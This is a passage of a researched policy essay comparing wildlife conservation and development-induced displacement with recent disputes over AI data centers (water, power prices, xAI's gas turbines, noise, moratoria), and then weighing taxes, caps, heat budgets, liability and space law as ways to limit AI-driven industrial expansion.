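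**American bison.** Tens of millions of bison once lived on the Great Plains. Hunters killed them fastest after about 1870, when European tanners learned to make their hides into industrial leather. Some US Army officers also welcomed the slaughter because it deprived Native nations of food. About 1,000 bison were left by 1889. A few ranchers who had caught calves, and soldiers who guarded Yellowstone National Park, kept the species alive. North America now has about half a million bison, but most are livestock. Only 20,000 to 30,000 live in herds managed for conservation, on less than 1% of the species' former range, much of which is now used for wheat and cattle.

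The baiji was a dolphin that lived only in China's Yangtze River. About 400 remained around 1980, and from 1989 it had the highest level of legal protection in China. But crews kept using nets and hooks that killed dolphins by accident, and ships and dams changed the river. In 2006 a six-week survey of its whole range found none. China did not close the river to fishing until 2021. The number of Yangtze finless porpoises rose from about 1,010 in 2017 to about 1,250 in 2022, which suggests that stronger enforcement might have saved the baiji if it had come 30 years earlier.

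### Which conditions mattered?

People who study these cases often attribute successful protection to its low cost, substitutes for what industry was taking, public affection, an owner or police force, and early action. The cases support some of these explanations better than others.

| Species | Substitutes | Cheap to protect | People valued it | Someone owned or policed it | Action before collapse |
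|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whales | Eventually | By 1986 | Widely by the 1970s | Partly | For some species |
| Mountain gorillas | Little spare farmland | No, but tourism pays | Yes | Yes, heavily | No |
| Bald eagles | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only in Alaska and Canada |
| Bison | For hides, not for land | Only in small herds | Few people with power did | Only near the end | No |
| Baiji | Few | No | Yes, in law | Hardly | Yes, on paper |

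Five famous cases cannot prove a rule, but one exception can show that a condition is not always necessary. Early action was not necessary for survival, since the Virunga gorillas recovered from about 250 animals and bison from about 1,000. It was also not sufficient, since legal protection did not save the baiji even though it began while hundreds were alive. Protection did not have to be cheap either, because the gorillas survived with some of the most intensive protection any wild animal has received.

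Substitutes helped protect wildlife, but only when industry had no new use for the resource. Kerosene made whale oil less valuable for lamps, but its use in margarine later made it valuable again. As long as companies keep inventing products, the same can happen with almost any resource, including land and sunlight.

In every recovery, somebody valued the species and somebody could stop others from destroying it. The baiji lacked effective policing. Bison met both conditions only after nearly all of them were dead, and by then farmers and ranchers held the land. Whales did better partly because their habitat had not been turned into farmland while their numbers were low.

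Conservationists count a species as saved if enough animals survive to breed. By that standard, the humpbacks off Brazil are a success, even though their population once fell by more than 96%. The same loss among 8 billion people would leave about 320 million and would be the worst disaster in history, even if the population later recovered.

### People who had to move

The Bwindi forest was also home to the Batwa, who hunted and gathered there. Uganda made it a national park in 1991 and evicted the Batwa without consulting them. For *Batwa Indigenous Peoples forced eviction for "Conservation"*, Kokunda, Nahabwe and colleagues (2023) interviewed 19 Batwa adults, who described beatings, hunger and life as squatters on other people's land. One sometimes went without food for four or five days in a week. *Is the effect of precipitation on acute gastrointestinal illness in southwestern Uganda*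 reports that the Batwa received no compensation and still have higher infant mortality than their neighbors.

Farmers around Bwindi had more success. They also lost income when it became a park, and some fought violently with the wildlife authority. *Profiling unauthorized natural resource users for better targeting of conservation interventions* describes how the park then let approved users collect honey, wild yams and medicinal plants. The Batwa, less than 1% of the district's population, had far less bargaining power. They petitioned Uganda's Constitutional Court in 2013, according to *Seasonality, climate change, and food security during pregnancy*. The court ruled for them in 2021, 30 years after the eviction.

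Industry has displaced many more people than parks have. The World Commission on Dams, whose members included both builders and opponents of dams, estimated in 2000 that large dams had displaced 40 to 80 million people. The Three Gorges Dam in China displaced about 1.3 million. Mines in India displaced about 2.5 million between 1950 and 1990. In Cambodia, the human rights group LICADHO counted more than half a million people affected between 2000 and 2014 by land conflicts, many of which were over sugar and rubber plantations. Michael Cernea, a sociologist who advised the World Bank, estimated that development projects of all kinds displaced about 15 million people a year in the early 2000s.

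Most of the displaced people whom researchers have followed became poorer. In 2005 the anthropologist Thayer Scudder compared 44 dams with enough data to judge living standards after resettlement. Living standards for most of the people who had to move fell at 36 of the dams, recovered to their earlier level at five and improved at three. Researchers had chosen which dams to study, so the proportions may not hold for all dams, but the pattern is strong.

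Cernea argued that cash compensation usually fails even when governments pay it. Compensation covers houses and fields that people can prove they own, but seldom the forest where they gathered food, the river where they fished or the neighbors who lent them money. Payments often arrive late. When thousands of families look for new farms at once, they push up the price of land, so a fair payment for the old farm may not buy another one. An industry that spread over a whole region would make this problem worse.

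Resettlement can succeed. When Costa Rica built the Arenal Dam in the 1970s, planners moved about 2,500 people to sites that the residents had helped to choose, gave them farmland and supported them until their new crops brought in income. Most became better off within several years. In 2003 and 2011, Brooke Wilmsen surveyed families displaced by the Three Gorges Dam and found that many recovered after initial hardship, helped by state investment and a fast-growing economy. Both results fit Shulman's expectation that a rich society could look after people displaced by growth, though they also depended on governments choosing to spend the money.

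### When title and consent helped

Legal title to land can keep industry out before it does damage. Allen Blackman and colleagues found in 2017 that forest clearing fell by more than three-quarters around the time Indigenous communities in the Peruvian Amazon received title to their land. The study covered only about two years after each title and measured forest clearing, not evictions, but clearing matters for displacement because people who live from a forest need its trees.

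A right to refuse can be even stronger. In 2013 India's Supreme Court ordered village councils near the Niyamgiri hills to vote on a company's plan to mine the hills for bauxite, the ore of aluminum. All 12 councils voted against the mine, and the government rejected it. The villagers were poor and the ore was valuable, but the court had the power to give their refusal legal force.

Owning property does not protect people from displacement when the government sides with the buyer, and a majority that expects to gain can outvote the people who have to move. In 1981 Detroit used its power of compulsory purchase to clear a neighborhood of about 4,200 people for a General Motors factory. The residents could vote, many owned their homes, and they sued. Michigan's highest court allowed the project because it would bring jobs, and did not reject that reasoning until 2004, long after the houses were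 gone.

### What these cases imply for AI

Each condition for protecting wildlife has a counterpart in the debate about AI.

| Condition | Counterpart for people and AI | What could make it fail |
|---|---|---|
| Substitutes | Industry can use deserts or space instead of inhabited land | It finds uses for both |
| Cheap protection | Sparing Earth takes a tiny share of an AI's eventual resources | Rivals gain a lasting lead during even a short delay |
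| Someone values the species | AI systems care about people, or people still control them | AI is indifferent and people have lost control |
| An owner or police force | Courts and regulators enforce limits on AI-run companies | The companies become stronger than the enforcers |
| Early action | Limits take effect before industry starts doubling quickly | Governments wait for visible damage |

Early action matters more for preventing human displacement by AI industry than it did for protecting wildlife. Bison could recover slowly because a few ranchers and soldiers had time to protect the last herds. If industry doubled every year, a delay like the 30 years between the baiji's legal protection and the fishing ban would allow 30 doublings, far more than Earth has room for.

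Unlike animals, people can own land, vote, sue, strike, explain what they need and shape the values of AI systems before those systems become powerful. If people keep these powers, the history of dams and mines is a better guide to what they face than the history of wildlife. It suggests that the main danger is to groups that are poor, few in number or without legal title to their land, and that an enforceable right to refuse could protect many of them.

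People would resemble wildlife if they lost these powers. A strike achieves little against a company that needs no workers, and a land title gives little protection if no court can enforce it. The Batwa could speak and had legal rights, but for decades almost nobody who could have helped them had to listen. Most of humanity could end up in that position if AI systems produced everything and also controlled enforcement. People might then survive only if they were liked, as horses did after losing their economic value.

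The comparison with conservation fails because conservation depends on humans caring about other species. Every species in the table that survived did so because some humans restrained others. In the 1970s, campaigners won support for whales partly by playing recordings of humpback songs, but their listeners were already capable of finding the songs beautiful. Christiano and Yudkowsky disagree about whether an AI would have any such capacity, and the success of human conservation can't settle the question.

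## What the disputes over data centers since 2023 show

Disputes over data centers show how well people can currently protect themselves from an industry that does not intend to harm them. People who live near data centers can vote, sue and speak at hearings, and the companies still need land, permits and power lines that people control. Since 2023, people have used these powers to stop some projects and change others, but some companies have found ways to avoid these limits.

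### Water in Chile and Uruguay

Central Chile has had a drought since about 2010. In Cerrillos, a district of Santiago, Google planned a data center that could take up to 169 liters of water a second for cooling, about as much as 80,000 people use at home. Residents campaigned against it, and in February 2024 an environmental court partly revoked the permit because the review had not considered how climate change would affect the aquifer. In September, Google said it would start over with an air-cooled design.

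Google made a similar change in Uruguay. The sociologist Daniel Pena had to go to court to learn that a data center planned near Montevideo would use 7.6 million liters of drinking water a day, enough for 55,000 people. The figure came out in 2023, during a drought so severe that the city's tap water turned salty. Google switched to air cooling, which spared the drinking water but usually takes more electricity, and the government approved the new design.

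Both sides in these disputes make errors of scale. The Cerrillos data center would have used only about 0.015% of the water that Chile withdraws each year, but that percentage does not show the effect on the district's aquifer. In the United States, data centers' direct water use in 2023 equaled about 0.1% of what public water systems supply, but in The Dalles, a small town in Oregon, Google's data centers used more than a quarter of the town's water in 2021. Exaggeration is also common. Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI* (2025) stated that the Cerrillos site would use over a thousand times as much water as the district's residents. The mistake came from confusing liters with cubic meters, and Hao later corrected it.

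### Who pays for new power plants

PJM, the largest US grid operator, serves 67 million people in 13 states and Washington, DC. It holds auctions that pay power plants to be available in a future year, and customers cover these payments through their bills. The price rose from $29 per megawatt-day for the year that began in June 2024 to $270 for the next. PJM's independent market monitor attributed $9.3 billion of the second auction's $14.7 billion total to existing and expected data centers. That is about $140 for each person in the region, though businesses pay much of it. The monitor compared the auction with a hypothetical one in which data centers used no power, so the estimate also reflects how slowly new power plants can connect to the grid.

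Pennsylvania's governor complained to federal regulators, and PJM agreed to cap the price. The price reached the cap, about $330, in both of the next two auctions. Customers avoided a larger increase, but the shortage of power plants remained.

Ohio put more of the risk on the companies. In 2025, its regulators ordered new data centers served by the utility AEP Ohio to pay for at least 85% of the power they reserve, even if they use less, for up to 12 years. Requests for connections then fell from 30 GW to 13 GW. Many of the withdrawn requests were probably speculative, so the fall does not mean that companies canceled 17 GW of real projects.

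### xAI's turbines

xAI's Colossus 2 data center is in Memphis, Tennessee, but most of its power comes from gas turbines about 1.5 km away in Southaven, Mississippi. Gaffney, in *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI’s Colossus*, reports that the grid could not deliver enough electricity in time, so the company brought in turbines on trailers. Mississippi's regulator exempted them from air permits because they were mobile and each would stay for less than a year.

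The pollution crossed back into Tennessee. In *Temporary gas turbines powering a US AI data center*, Qiang, Huang and colleagues (2026) used satellite measurements and found that nitrogen dioxide within 5 km of the turbines was about 50% higher from April to July 2026 than in the two previous years. It was the most unusual increase at any of 656 US urban locations since 2020. About 116,000 people live in the area with the clearest increase, two-thirds of them in Tennessee. The nearest recently active official monitor for nitrogen dioxide is 25 km away.

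Researchers disagree about how much the turbines emit.

| Estimate | Nitrogen oxides, kg per hour |
|---|---|
| Limit for the permanent plant that xAI is building | 47 |
| Qiang and colleagues, from turbine models and operating records | 216 |
| Gauld and colleagues, from satellite measurements | 870 |

Gauld, Varon and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space*, corrected their satellite estimate by testing the method on seven power plants with known emissions. But those plants are far from cities, while Southaven's plume mixes with pollution from Memphis traffic. Gas delivery records and tests of similar turbines support the lower estimate, unless Southaven's turbines emit much more NOx per unit of gas than the ones tested.

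Qiang and colleagues estimate that the turbines cause about 4.4 early deaths a year if they emit 216 kg per hour. If deaths rise in proportion to emissions, 870 kg per hour would cause about 18. The added risk to any one neighbor is small, since half the deaths occur more than 150 km away and about 1,000 of the 116,000 nearby residents die in a normal year. The estimate leaves out asthma and several other kinds of harm. Only 18% of the deaths occur in Mississippi, the state that authorized the turbines.

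Catalytic filters would prevent nearly 90% of these deaths. A 2025 permit for xAI's earlier Memphis data center requires them on 15 turbines, but only 14 of the 69 turbines in Southaven had them by late July 2026. Filters on new turbines would prevent damage worth about 1.5 times their cost over 30 years, but only 18% of their cost over one year. A regulator who counted only the damage within Mississippi would reject the filters even on a 30-year estimate.

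The filters are cheap compared with what the data center can earn. At the researchers' cost per ton, filtering the whole fleet would cost about $23 million a year over 30 years, or roughly $200 million if xAI had to recover the full cost in one year. Gaffney cites an estimate that AI data centers bring in $10 million to $12 million a year per megawatt. A data center of about 1 GW would therefore bring in roughly $30 million a day, so a week's delay could cost as much as the filters. This fits the competition view, in which a company may refuse a cheap protection if installing it takes time.

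The lawsuit over xAI's gas turbines in Mississippi has moved more slowly than their installation. The NAACP, a civil rights group, sued in April 2026, and the fleet grew from less than 0.7 GW to 1.8 GW between March and July. Stan (2026), in *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*, reports that the judge refused on October 30 to dismiss the case and found that the turbines did not qualify for the mobile exemption. The Justice Department had also tried to end the case, arguing that a shutdown would threaten national security.

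The NAACP is asking for fines of up to $124,426 a day for each violation. If each of the 27 turbines in its complaint counted as one violation, the maximum would be $3.4 million a day, or a little over a tenth of the estimated revenue. An order to install filters or shut down would matter much more than the fines. Mississippi has barred additional temporary turbines and set dates for removing the existing ones, and the permanent plant must have filters. But turbines can cause harm elsewhere after they are moved. South Australia's government bought nine for emergencies in 2017, and private operators later moved them to two other power stations under 25-year leases.

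### Noise that the usual scale misses

In Southaven, a $7 million wall has done little to quiet the turbines. CBS News' *Mississippi homeowners blame a noisy data center plant for sleepless nights* reports that the mayor advised residents to "consider selling". One neighbor told WPLN News that the noise had probably made the house hard to sell. Another, whose family lives on a landscaper's wage of $21 an hour, told Gaffney they could not afford to move. This comes close to literal displacement, although residents who cannot sell their homes have to stay.

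Noise fell for residents near Amazon's data centers in Prince William County, Virginia, after the company replaced its fans. *Noise Emissions from Hyperscale AI Data Centers* (Bray and Dominici, 2026) reports levels of about 58 to 65 decibels at the Great Oak subdivision before the change and 48 to 55 afterward. A 10-decibel drop makes noise seem roughly half as loud. Residents say the new fans cost about $30 million.

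Data centers often hum at 70 to 140 hertz, and such low sound passes easily over barriers and through walls. The usual decibel scale discounts low tones to imitate human hearing, subtracting about 16 decibels at 125 hertz. A site can therefore meet a legal limit and still keep people awake. Prince William County has moved toward limits that give low tones more weight.

Most of these readings came from residents' own meters, and Bray and Dominici found no peer-reviewed noise measurements at any named US site. The best survey they found covered a Microsoft data center near Sydney, where a permit required the company to commission one.

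### Land in northern Virginia

The Digital Gateway in Prince William County would have put 22 million square feet of data centers on about 2,100 acres beside a Civil War battlefield. The site is only about 1% of the county, but the project would have replaced open land with buildings, substations and power lines. All Virginia News' *Failed Digital Gateway data center project changed Northern Virginia’s future* (2026) reports that the idea began with landowners and homeowners who wanted to sell to developers. Property rights therefore favored the project, and opponents had to rely on public control over land use.

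Prince William County approved the rezoning in December 2023, but Virginia's Court of Appeals later voided it in a dispute over whether the county had given proper public notice. The developer QTS dropped its appeal in July 2026. That month the county's elected supervisors unanimously rejected a plan for another site of nearly 2,000 acres, according to WTOP News' *Prince William Co. supervisors deny 2,000-acre Dulles South data center plans* (2026). In September the supervisors voted to end automatic approvals for data centers.

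A court victory on procedural grounds may not last. In November 2026 a judge stopped construction of a Google data center in Botetourt County, Virginia, because the county supervisors had not properly announced a vote on it. All Virginia News' *Judge halts Google data center construction in Botetourt County* (2026) reports that the board must hold a public hearing before it acts again. The supervisors can then approve the project.

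### Ballots and moratoria

Voters favored tighter control of data centers in 46 of the 47 local ballot measures decided in 2026 by November 4, according to a count by the election tracker Ballotpedia cited in *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash* (Greenwood, 2026). The one exception was in North Dakota, according to *Voters across the country reject data centers* (Whalen, 2026). The measures ranged from bans to advice for local officials. In Port Washington, Wisconsin, for example, 66% of voters chose to require public approval of large tax-financing districts, which cities can use to support data centers.

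These results overstate how united the country is, because measures usually reach the ballot where opponents have already organized. Polls without this problem still show wide opposition. In a UMass Amherst poll, only 11% of Americans supported building an AI data center in their own community.

Many local governments have adopted moratoria, or temporary halts to new construction. According to Aton's *Coming to a county near you* (2026), most states had at least one city or county that had moved to pause data centers by August 2026. New York had a statewide moratorium, but Maine's governor vetoed a similar law. In California, early results in June pointed to an easy win for a permanent ban in Monterey Park. LAist's *California cities pull the plug on data centers* (2026) counts at least 26 resolutions, moratoria or bans that Californians had passed or proposed since June.

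Boise, Idaho, adopted a moratorium on very large data centers in November even though it had received no applications to build one. Acting this early is easier because no company has yet spent money on a site. But most moratoria only give officials time to write rules, and those rules may let construction resume.

The mayor of Lochbuie, Colorado, writes in *My Town Passed a Data Center Moratorium* (Jeffrey, 2026) that nearly 500 cities, towns and counties have adopted or are considering a moratorium on data centers. The United States has about 39,000 local governments of these kinds, so developers still have many places to try. When Lochbuie, which is short of water, paused data centers for five years, a developer proposed one in neighboring Brighton, then withdrew it because of opposition there.

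### The industry's case

Some communities benefit greatly from data centers. Loudoun County, Virginia, which has the world's largest concentration of them, collects roughly $900 million a year in taxes from the industry, so it can tax homeowners less. Supporters told Fortune (2025) that data centers bring growth to regions that have long lacked it.

Data centers bring fewer jobs than most industries of their size. Virginia's legislative auditors estimated in 2024 that a typical 250,000-square-foot building employs about 50 people once it is running, though construction can employ 1,500 at its peak. At that rate, the Digital Gateway would have had about 4,400 permanent workers. The auditors also found that most data centers in the state used no more water than a large office building. They concluded that the industry was then paying its full share of power costs, but that its growth would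 probably raise other customers' bills.

Companies have also offered to reduce the harm. Microsoft has designed data centers that recirculate their cooling water instead of evaporating it, and expects each site to save more than 125 million liters a year. In January 2026 it promised to pay electricity rates that cover its full costs and to stop asking for local property tax reductions. Such promises are easier to trust when a contract or permit makes them binding, as the Ohio rules do for power.

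### Where the projects went next

The research service Heatmap Pro counted at least 25 US data center projects that developers canceled in 2025 after local opposition, which together would have used 4.7 GW. Local refusal does not always end a project. In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, unanimously declined to annex the site of a large data center, which denied the project city water. The developer continued to pursue the project on the same land and switched to air cooling.

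Data centers' share of Ireland's metered electricity use rose from 5% in 2015 to 22% in 2024. As the grid ran short, its operator largely stopped offering new connections around Dublin in the early 2020s, so some developers asked to connect to the gas network and generate their own power. In December 2025 the energy regulator reopened the grid to data centers that provide enough generation or storage to match their demand and, after a transition, get most of their power from new Irish renewables.

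When Singapore paused new data centers from 2019 to 2022, construction moved across the border to the Malaysian state of Johor. Operating and planned capacity there grew from about 10 megawatts in 2021 to more than 1,300 in 2024. Cheaper land and power would have drawn some of this growth even without the pause. By late 2025, Johor was also restricting data centers that used too much water.

| Place | What people could refuse | What developers did |
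|---|---|---|
| Santiago | Environmental permit | Gave up water cooling |
| Prince William County | Rezoning | Dropped the project |
| Tucson | City water | Stayed outside the city and changed the cooling |
| Dublin | Grid connection | Sought gas for their own power plants |
| Singapore | Permission to build | Built more in Johor |
| Southaven | Air permit, still in court | Kept the turbines running |

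People had the most success when they, or officials and courts willing to act for them, could withhold something a company needed. Refusing only one input, such as water or a grid connection, tended to change a data center's design and could replace one harm with another. The residents of southern Memphis had the least control because the turbines stood in a state where they could not vote.

More companies are now avoiding the grid, as xAI did. In a report cited by WPLN News, the Environmental Integrity Project counted more than 70 planned US data centers with a combined 143 GW of their own gas power, many in states that welcome the industry. Companies will probably not build all of it, but the total is about 30 times the capacity of the projects that Heatmap Pro counted as canceled in 2025.

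### Does the harm shrink or only move?

Suppose a share s of the capacity that communities block gets built elsewhere, where each megawatt does h times as much harm. The total harm from the blocked capacity is multiplied by s × h. If 90% of it moves to places where it does half as much harm, the total falls by 55%. If the same 90% runs on unfiltered gas turbines and does twice as much harm, the total rises by 80%, so a community can win its dispute and still leave people as a whole worse off.

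Nobody has good estimates of s or h. To estimate s, researchers would need to find out whether the developer of each rejected project, or the customer who wanted the computing power, built the same capacity elsewhere. To estimate h, they would need data on emissions, water use and noise at the new site and the number of people exposed. Companies often plan several sites and build only one, so a new project in the next county does not prove that the first one moved there.

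Close votes could help distinguish construction that a moratorium pushed elsewhere from growth that would have happened there anyway. In October 2026 the Memphis City Council rejected an 18-month moratorium in a 6–6 tie, then passed a 135-day one by 7 to 5. Places where a moratorium barely passed probably resemble those where it barely failed, so comparing what developers later built in and around each group would show how much construction a moratorium prevents and how much it moves. New York's moratorium allows a larger test. If construction in neighboring states speeds up by about as much as New York's slows down, the moratorium has mostly moved construction. If it does not, and growth elsewhere also stays on its earlier path, the moratorium has reduced the total.

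## Which rules could keep expansion within human limits?

A moratorium in one county can push a data center into the next, so a rule meant to protect people in general has to cover every place industry could go. It also has to keep working while industry doubles. Economists and lawyers have developed several tools for dealing with unintended harm, and each requires different knowledge and powers.

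### Taxes on harm

In *The Economics of Welfare* (1920), the economist Arthur Pigou proposed taxing an activity according to the harm that one more unit of it does to others. A company then reduces the harm wherever that is cheaper than paying the tax. The regulator has to measure the harm and put a price on it, but does not need to know how to reduce it.

xAI's turbines in Southaven show how much, or how little, such a tax might achieve. Filters for the whole fleet would cost about $23 million a year. If they prevented 1.5 times as much damage, the tax on that damage would be about $35 million a year. A company that planned to run turbines for decades would save money by installing the filters. But the data center may take in about $30 million a day, so paying a year's tax would be cheaper than waiting two days for filters. By Pigou's standard this result is efficient, because the company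 gains more than its neighbors lose. The neighbors still breathe the exhaust, and they receive compensation only if the government chooses to pay it.

### Bargaining over rights

Ronald Coase replied to Pigou in *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960), arguing that if rights are clear and bargaining costs nothing, the two sides will agree on the efficient outcome no matter who holds the right. Suppose quieter fans would cost a data center $30 million and its neighbors value the quiet at $40 million. If the neighbors have a right to quiet, the company buys the fans. If the company has a right to make noise, the neighbors can pay for the fans and still be $10 million better off.

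They can do so only if they have $30 million. Someone living on $3 a day cannot pay an AI company to leave a field alone, but can refuse to sell a field they own. Coase's argument is therefore a reason to give people secure rights before the owners of the machines become much richer than everyone else.

Bargaining also works best between a few parties. Billions of people cannot negotiate with thousands of companies over air temperature, and anyone who refused to contribute would still benefit from the deal. Séb Krier of Google DeepMind argued in 2025 that AI agents could make large-scale bargaining practical by negotiating on each person's behalf. That would make deals easier to reach, but a poor person's agent would still have little to offer.

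### Tradable caps and Weitzman's result

With a tradable cap, a government sets the total amount of pollution, issues permits for that amount and lets companies buy and sell them. The United States began capping sulfur dioxide from power plants this way in 1995 and cut it to about half the 1980 level, more cheaply than most forecasters had expected. Plants had to measure their emissions continuously and owed an automatic fine if they exceeded their permits. When the European Union's carbon market opened in 2005, governments issued too many permits, and by 2007 the price had fallen almost to zero. O'Neill and colleagues favor caps on resources because a cap also prevents the rebound effect, since total use cannot rise above the cap however efficient machines become.

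A tax and a cap would have the same effect if the regulator knew exactly what cutting back would cost companies. Martin Weitzman's *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) compares them when the regulator gets that cost wrong. A tax fixes the price, so the amount of pollution turns out higher or lower than planned, while a cap fixes the amount and lets the price vary.

Let b be how steeply the harm from one more unit rises as pollution grows, and c how steeply the cost of removing one more unit rises as companies cut back. If both rise in straight lines, the expected advantage of a tax over a cap is

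σ²(c − b) / 2c²,

where σ² is the variance of the regulator's error about costs. The cap is better when b is larger than c. The expected loss from the regulator's error is (b/c)² times as large under a tax as under a cap, so if b is four times c, the tax does 16 times as badly.

A cap suits planetary heat because the harm would rise steeply as the hottest regions approached the limit of what the human body can survive. The costs are also extremely uncertain. The work machines do with one megawatt-hour might be worth $500 or $5 million, so a tax of $100 per megawatt-hour could slow expansion noticeably or have almost no effect.

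A small, brief excess over a heat cap would do little damage, since the oceans warm slowly and waste heat stops when the machines do. Similarly, many economists prefer a carbon dioxide tax to a cap because one year's emissions barely change the total in the air. But an industry that doubled every year would soon exceed its limit by a large amount, and its owners would resist switching off factories they had already built.

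### A heat budget of 1 watt per square meter

If governments capped waste heat at a planetary average of 1 watt (W) per square meter, the limit across Earth's 5.1×10¹⁴ square meters would be 5.1×10¹⁴ W, about 25 times present human energy use. With climate feedbacks, that much heat would eventually warm the planet by about 0.8°C. The cap would be reasonable only if greenhouse gas levels also fell, because extra heating from human activity is already about three times the planetary boundary.

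If all energy uses grew at the same rate, they would exhaust the budget after 4.7 doublings. That would take about 140 years at the recent pace, but less than five years if energy use doubled every year. Half of the budget would still be unused one doubling before it ran out.

Governments also need time to notice growth, agree on a response and stop the growth. If this takes R years and energy use doubles every T years, it grows by a factor of 2^(R/T) in the meantime. Governments must therefore start to respond by the time energy use reaches 2^(−R/T) of the budget.

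| Time needed to respond | Share of budget in use when the response must start, if energy use doubles every 2 years | If it doubles every year | If it doubles every month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 97% | 94% | 50% |
| 1 year | 71% | 50% | 0.02% |
| 9 years | 4% | 0.2% | Practically zero |

People already use about 4% of the budget. Governments took nine years to negotiate the law of the sea. If a heat agreement took as long and energy use doubled every two years, they would have to start talks almost as soon as that growth began. With a doubling time of one year, they would have to start when the self-building part of industry used only a twentieth as much energy as humanity uses today. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, compares the slowness of political institutions to that of Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings*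 who takes a day to say hello.

Faster measurement would help. National energy statistics often appear a year or more late, and if industry doubled every year, year-old figures would show half its true size. Power meters and infrared satellites could report within days. But regulators would do better to license power plants and solar farms before construction, count the heat each will add, and stop issuing licenses when the total reaches the budget. They would then not have to shut down anything already running, though they would need control over construction everywhere.

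Shulman suggests heat quotas in proportion to population. These could also give people an income. Divided equally among 8 billion people, the heat budget comes to about 64,000 W each, while the average person now uses about 2,400 W. If industry bought the rest at $10 per megawatt-hour of heat, each person would receive about $5,400 a year. This would help people without land buy food when machines compete for farmland.

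### Liability

Liability makes a company or country pay after it has done harm, so nobody has to set a price or a limit in advance. In 1978 the Soviet satellite Kosmos 954 scattered radioactive debris across northern Canada. Under a 1972 treaty, a country that launches an object into space owes compensation for damage the object does on the ground, whether or not the country was careless. Canada claimed about 6 million Canadian dollars and settled for 3 million.

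That case involved a single object with a known owner. A farmer who lost a harvest to the combined heat of a million factories could not show whose heat was responsible. Liability is also a weak deterrent when the possible harm exceeds what a company owns. A company worth $100 billion with a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion of harm expects to pay at most $1 billion, a hundredth of the expected harm. Compulsory insurance narrows the gap, but no insurer could cover a planetary disaster.

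### Land and sky reserved for people

A reserve forbids some uses of a place outright, so regulators do not have to estimate the harm from each project. A 1991 agreement bans mining in Antarctica, for example. Regulators can easily check such a boundary by satellite. To protect people, governments could reserve the third of the world's land that farms now occupy, or at least the 4% that would supply enough calories from wheat. But heat, smoke and water shortages cross boundaries, so governments would also have to cap them.

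The same approach could protect sunlight. Governments could agree that nobody may change the sunlight reaching Earth by more than 0.1%, about as much as the Sun's output varies over its 11-year cycle. A Dyson swarm that doubled every year and left no gap for Earth would break this rule about ten years before completion, early enough for people to object. Its builders could comply by leaving a gap, but governments would also need to limit infrared so that the swarm's heat didn't make Earth too hot.

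### Limits on the rate of growth

Governments could also limit how fast industry grows, even before they agree on a safe final size. If energy use grew 7% a year, it would double about every ten years and take 48 years to exhaust the heat budget. That would give researchers time to measure the damage and voters time to change their minds.

Equal growth limits would preserve the lead of countries that are already rich, so poorer ones would probably demand a higher limit. The greater weakness is that a country outside the agreement could overtake the members. If it started with 1% as much industry as all the members combined and doubled it every year while theirs grew by 7%, it would match them after a little more than seven years. Keeping the limit would be too risky for the members unless they could also stop the outsider.

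### Would some country always allow the robots?

Like Shulman, Binder expects factories to move to whichever place allows them, and doubts that laws could stop an industrial explosion. Even if the United States and China both gave up the robots, they would have to keep every other country from importing or developing them, and those countries would always be tempted.

The strongest counterexample is the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 agreement to stop making chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Every member of the United Nations has joined, and countries have phased out about 99% of the chemicals it controls. A few companies made most of these chemicals, and several could sell substitutes. Rich countries paid much of poorer countries' costs of making the change. Members also restricted trade in the chemicals with countries that hadn't joined, so staying out brought little profit.

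Even under this agreement, it took years to detect a violation. In 2018, scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, a banned chemical, had been rising since about 2012. Researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, and by 2019 emissions had fallen again. The problem lasted about seven years, and in that time an industry that doubled every two years would grow 11-fold.

Other agreements gave members easier ways out or weaker reasons to comply. Norway exempted itself from the whaling moratorium by filing an objection, and Japan left the whaling commission in 2019. Canada controlled most of the cod fishing off Newfoundland after 1977 but set its quotas too high, partly because its scientists had overestimated the number of fish. It had to close the fishery in 1992. Climate agreements have been the hardest to make work, because nearly every industry used fossil fuels and substitutes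 were expensive for decades. The United States never ratified the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, and Canada left it without penalty. The Paris Agreement lets each country choose its own target.

Like the Montreal Protocol, an agreement to limit physical expansion would be hard to violate secretly on a large scale. Factories are visible from orbit, and any industry that uses a lot of energy gives off a lot of heat. But the gains from cheating would be much larger than the profits from selling a banned refrigerant, and trade restrictions would become ineffective once a country's robots could make everything they needed.

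The best time to enforce the rules is therefore early, while robot makers still depend on a few suppliers for advanced chips and precision gearboxes. Binder may be right that some government would always want the robots, but it would still need those parts to build them. Nuclear controls are a somewhat encouraging precedent. Many countries could gain from having nuclear weapons, yet only nine have them, partly because governments control the supply of key materials and inspectors monitor the plants that process them.

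### What space law forbids

The main agreement on space is the Outer Space Treaty of 1967. It bars countries from claiming the Moon or another celestial body as their territory, according to *Continuing Legal Education Written Materials*, a set of course notes for lawyers. Countries must also authorize and supervise their companies in space and may not put nuclear weapons in orbit.

The treaty sets no limit on how much material a company may mine, how many solar collectors it may build or how much sunlight it may block. Since 2015, US law has let American companies own what they extract from an asteroid, and the US government holds that this does not amount to claiming territory. The Moon Agreement of 1979 would have led to an international system for managing lunar resources, but no major space power has ratified it.

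A country that lost sunlight could appeal to the Outer Space Treaty's requirement that members show "due regard" for one another's interests. It could not force the dispute into court, because the treaty has no compulsory settlement process. A separate 1977 convention bans changing the environment of Earth or space as a weapon, so it would not apply to a company that darkened the sky while generating power. Any country can leave the Outer Space Treaty on one year's notice, and a fast-growing industry could double in size in that time.

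Lawyers and activists also disagree about who space belongs to. Common Wealth's *Star Wars* (2025) describes space as a commons that the treaty protects and that wealthy countries and companies are trying to privatize. In November 2026, President Trump proclaimed space open to use and permanent settlement by American citizens, consistent with the country's international obligations. The proclamation calls space "the province of all humans". In Marcia Smith's *Trump Issues “American Declaration of Freedom in Space”* (2026), Scott Pace, a former White House space official, says this wording fits the treaty but does not legally make space a commons. The proclamation includes no funding or orders. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that the administration's new space policy does not mention the existing international rules.

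Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) lists a race for resources beyond Earth among the challenges that would force governments into decisions they could not easily reverse. A rule protecting Earth's sunlight would be easiest to agree on now, while no country has a space-based solar industry to defend.

### Proposals to pace AI development

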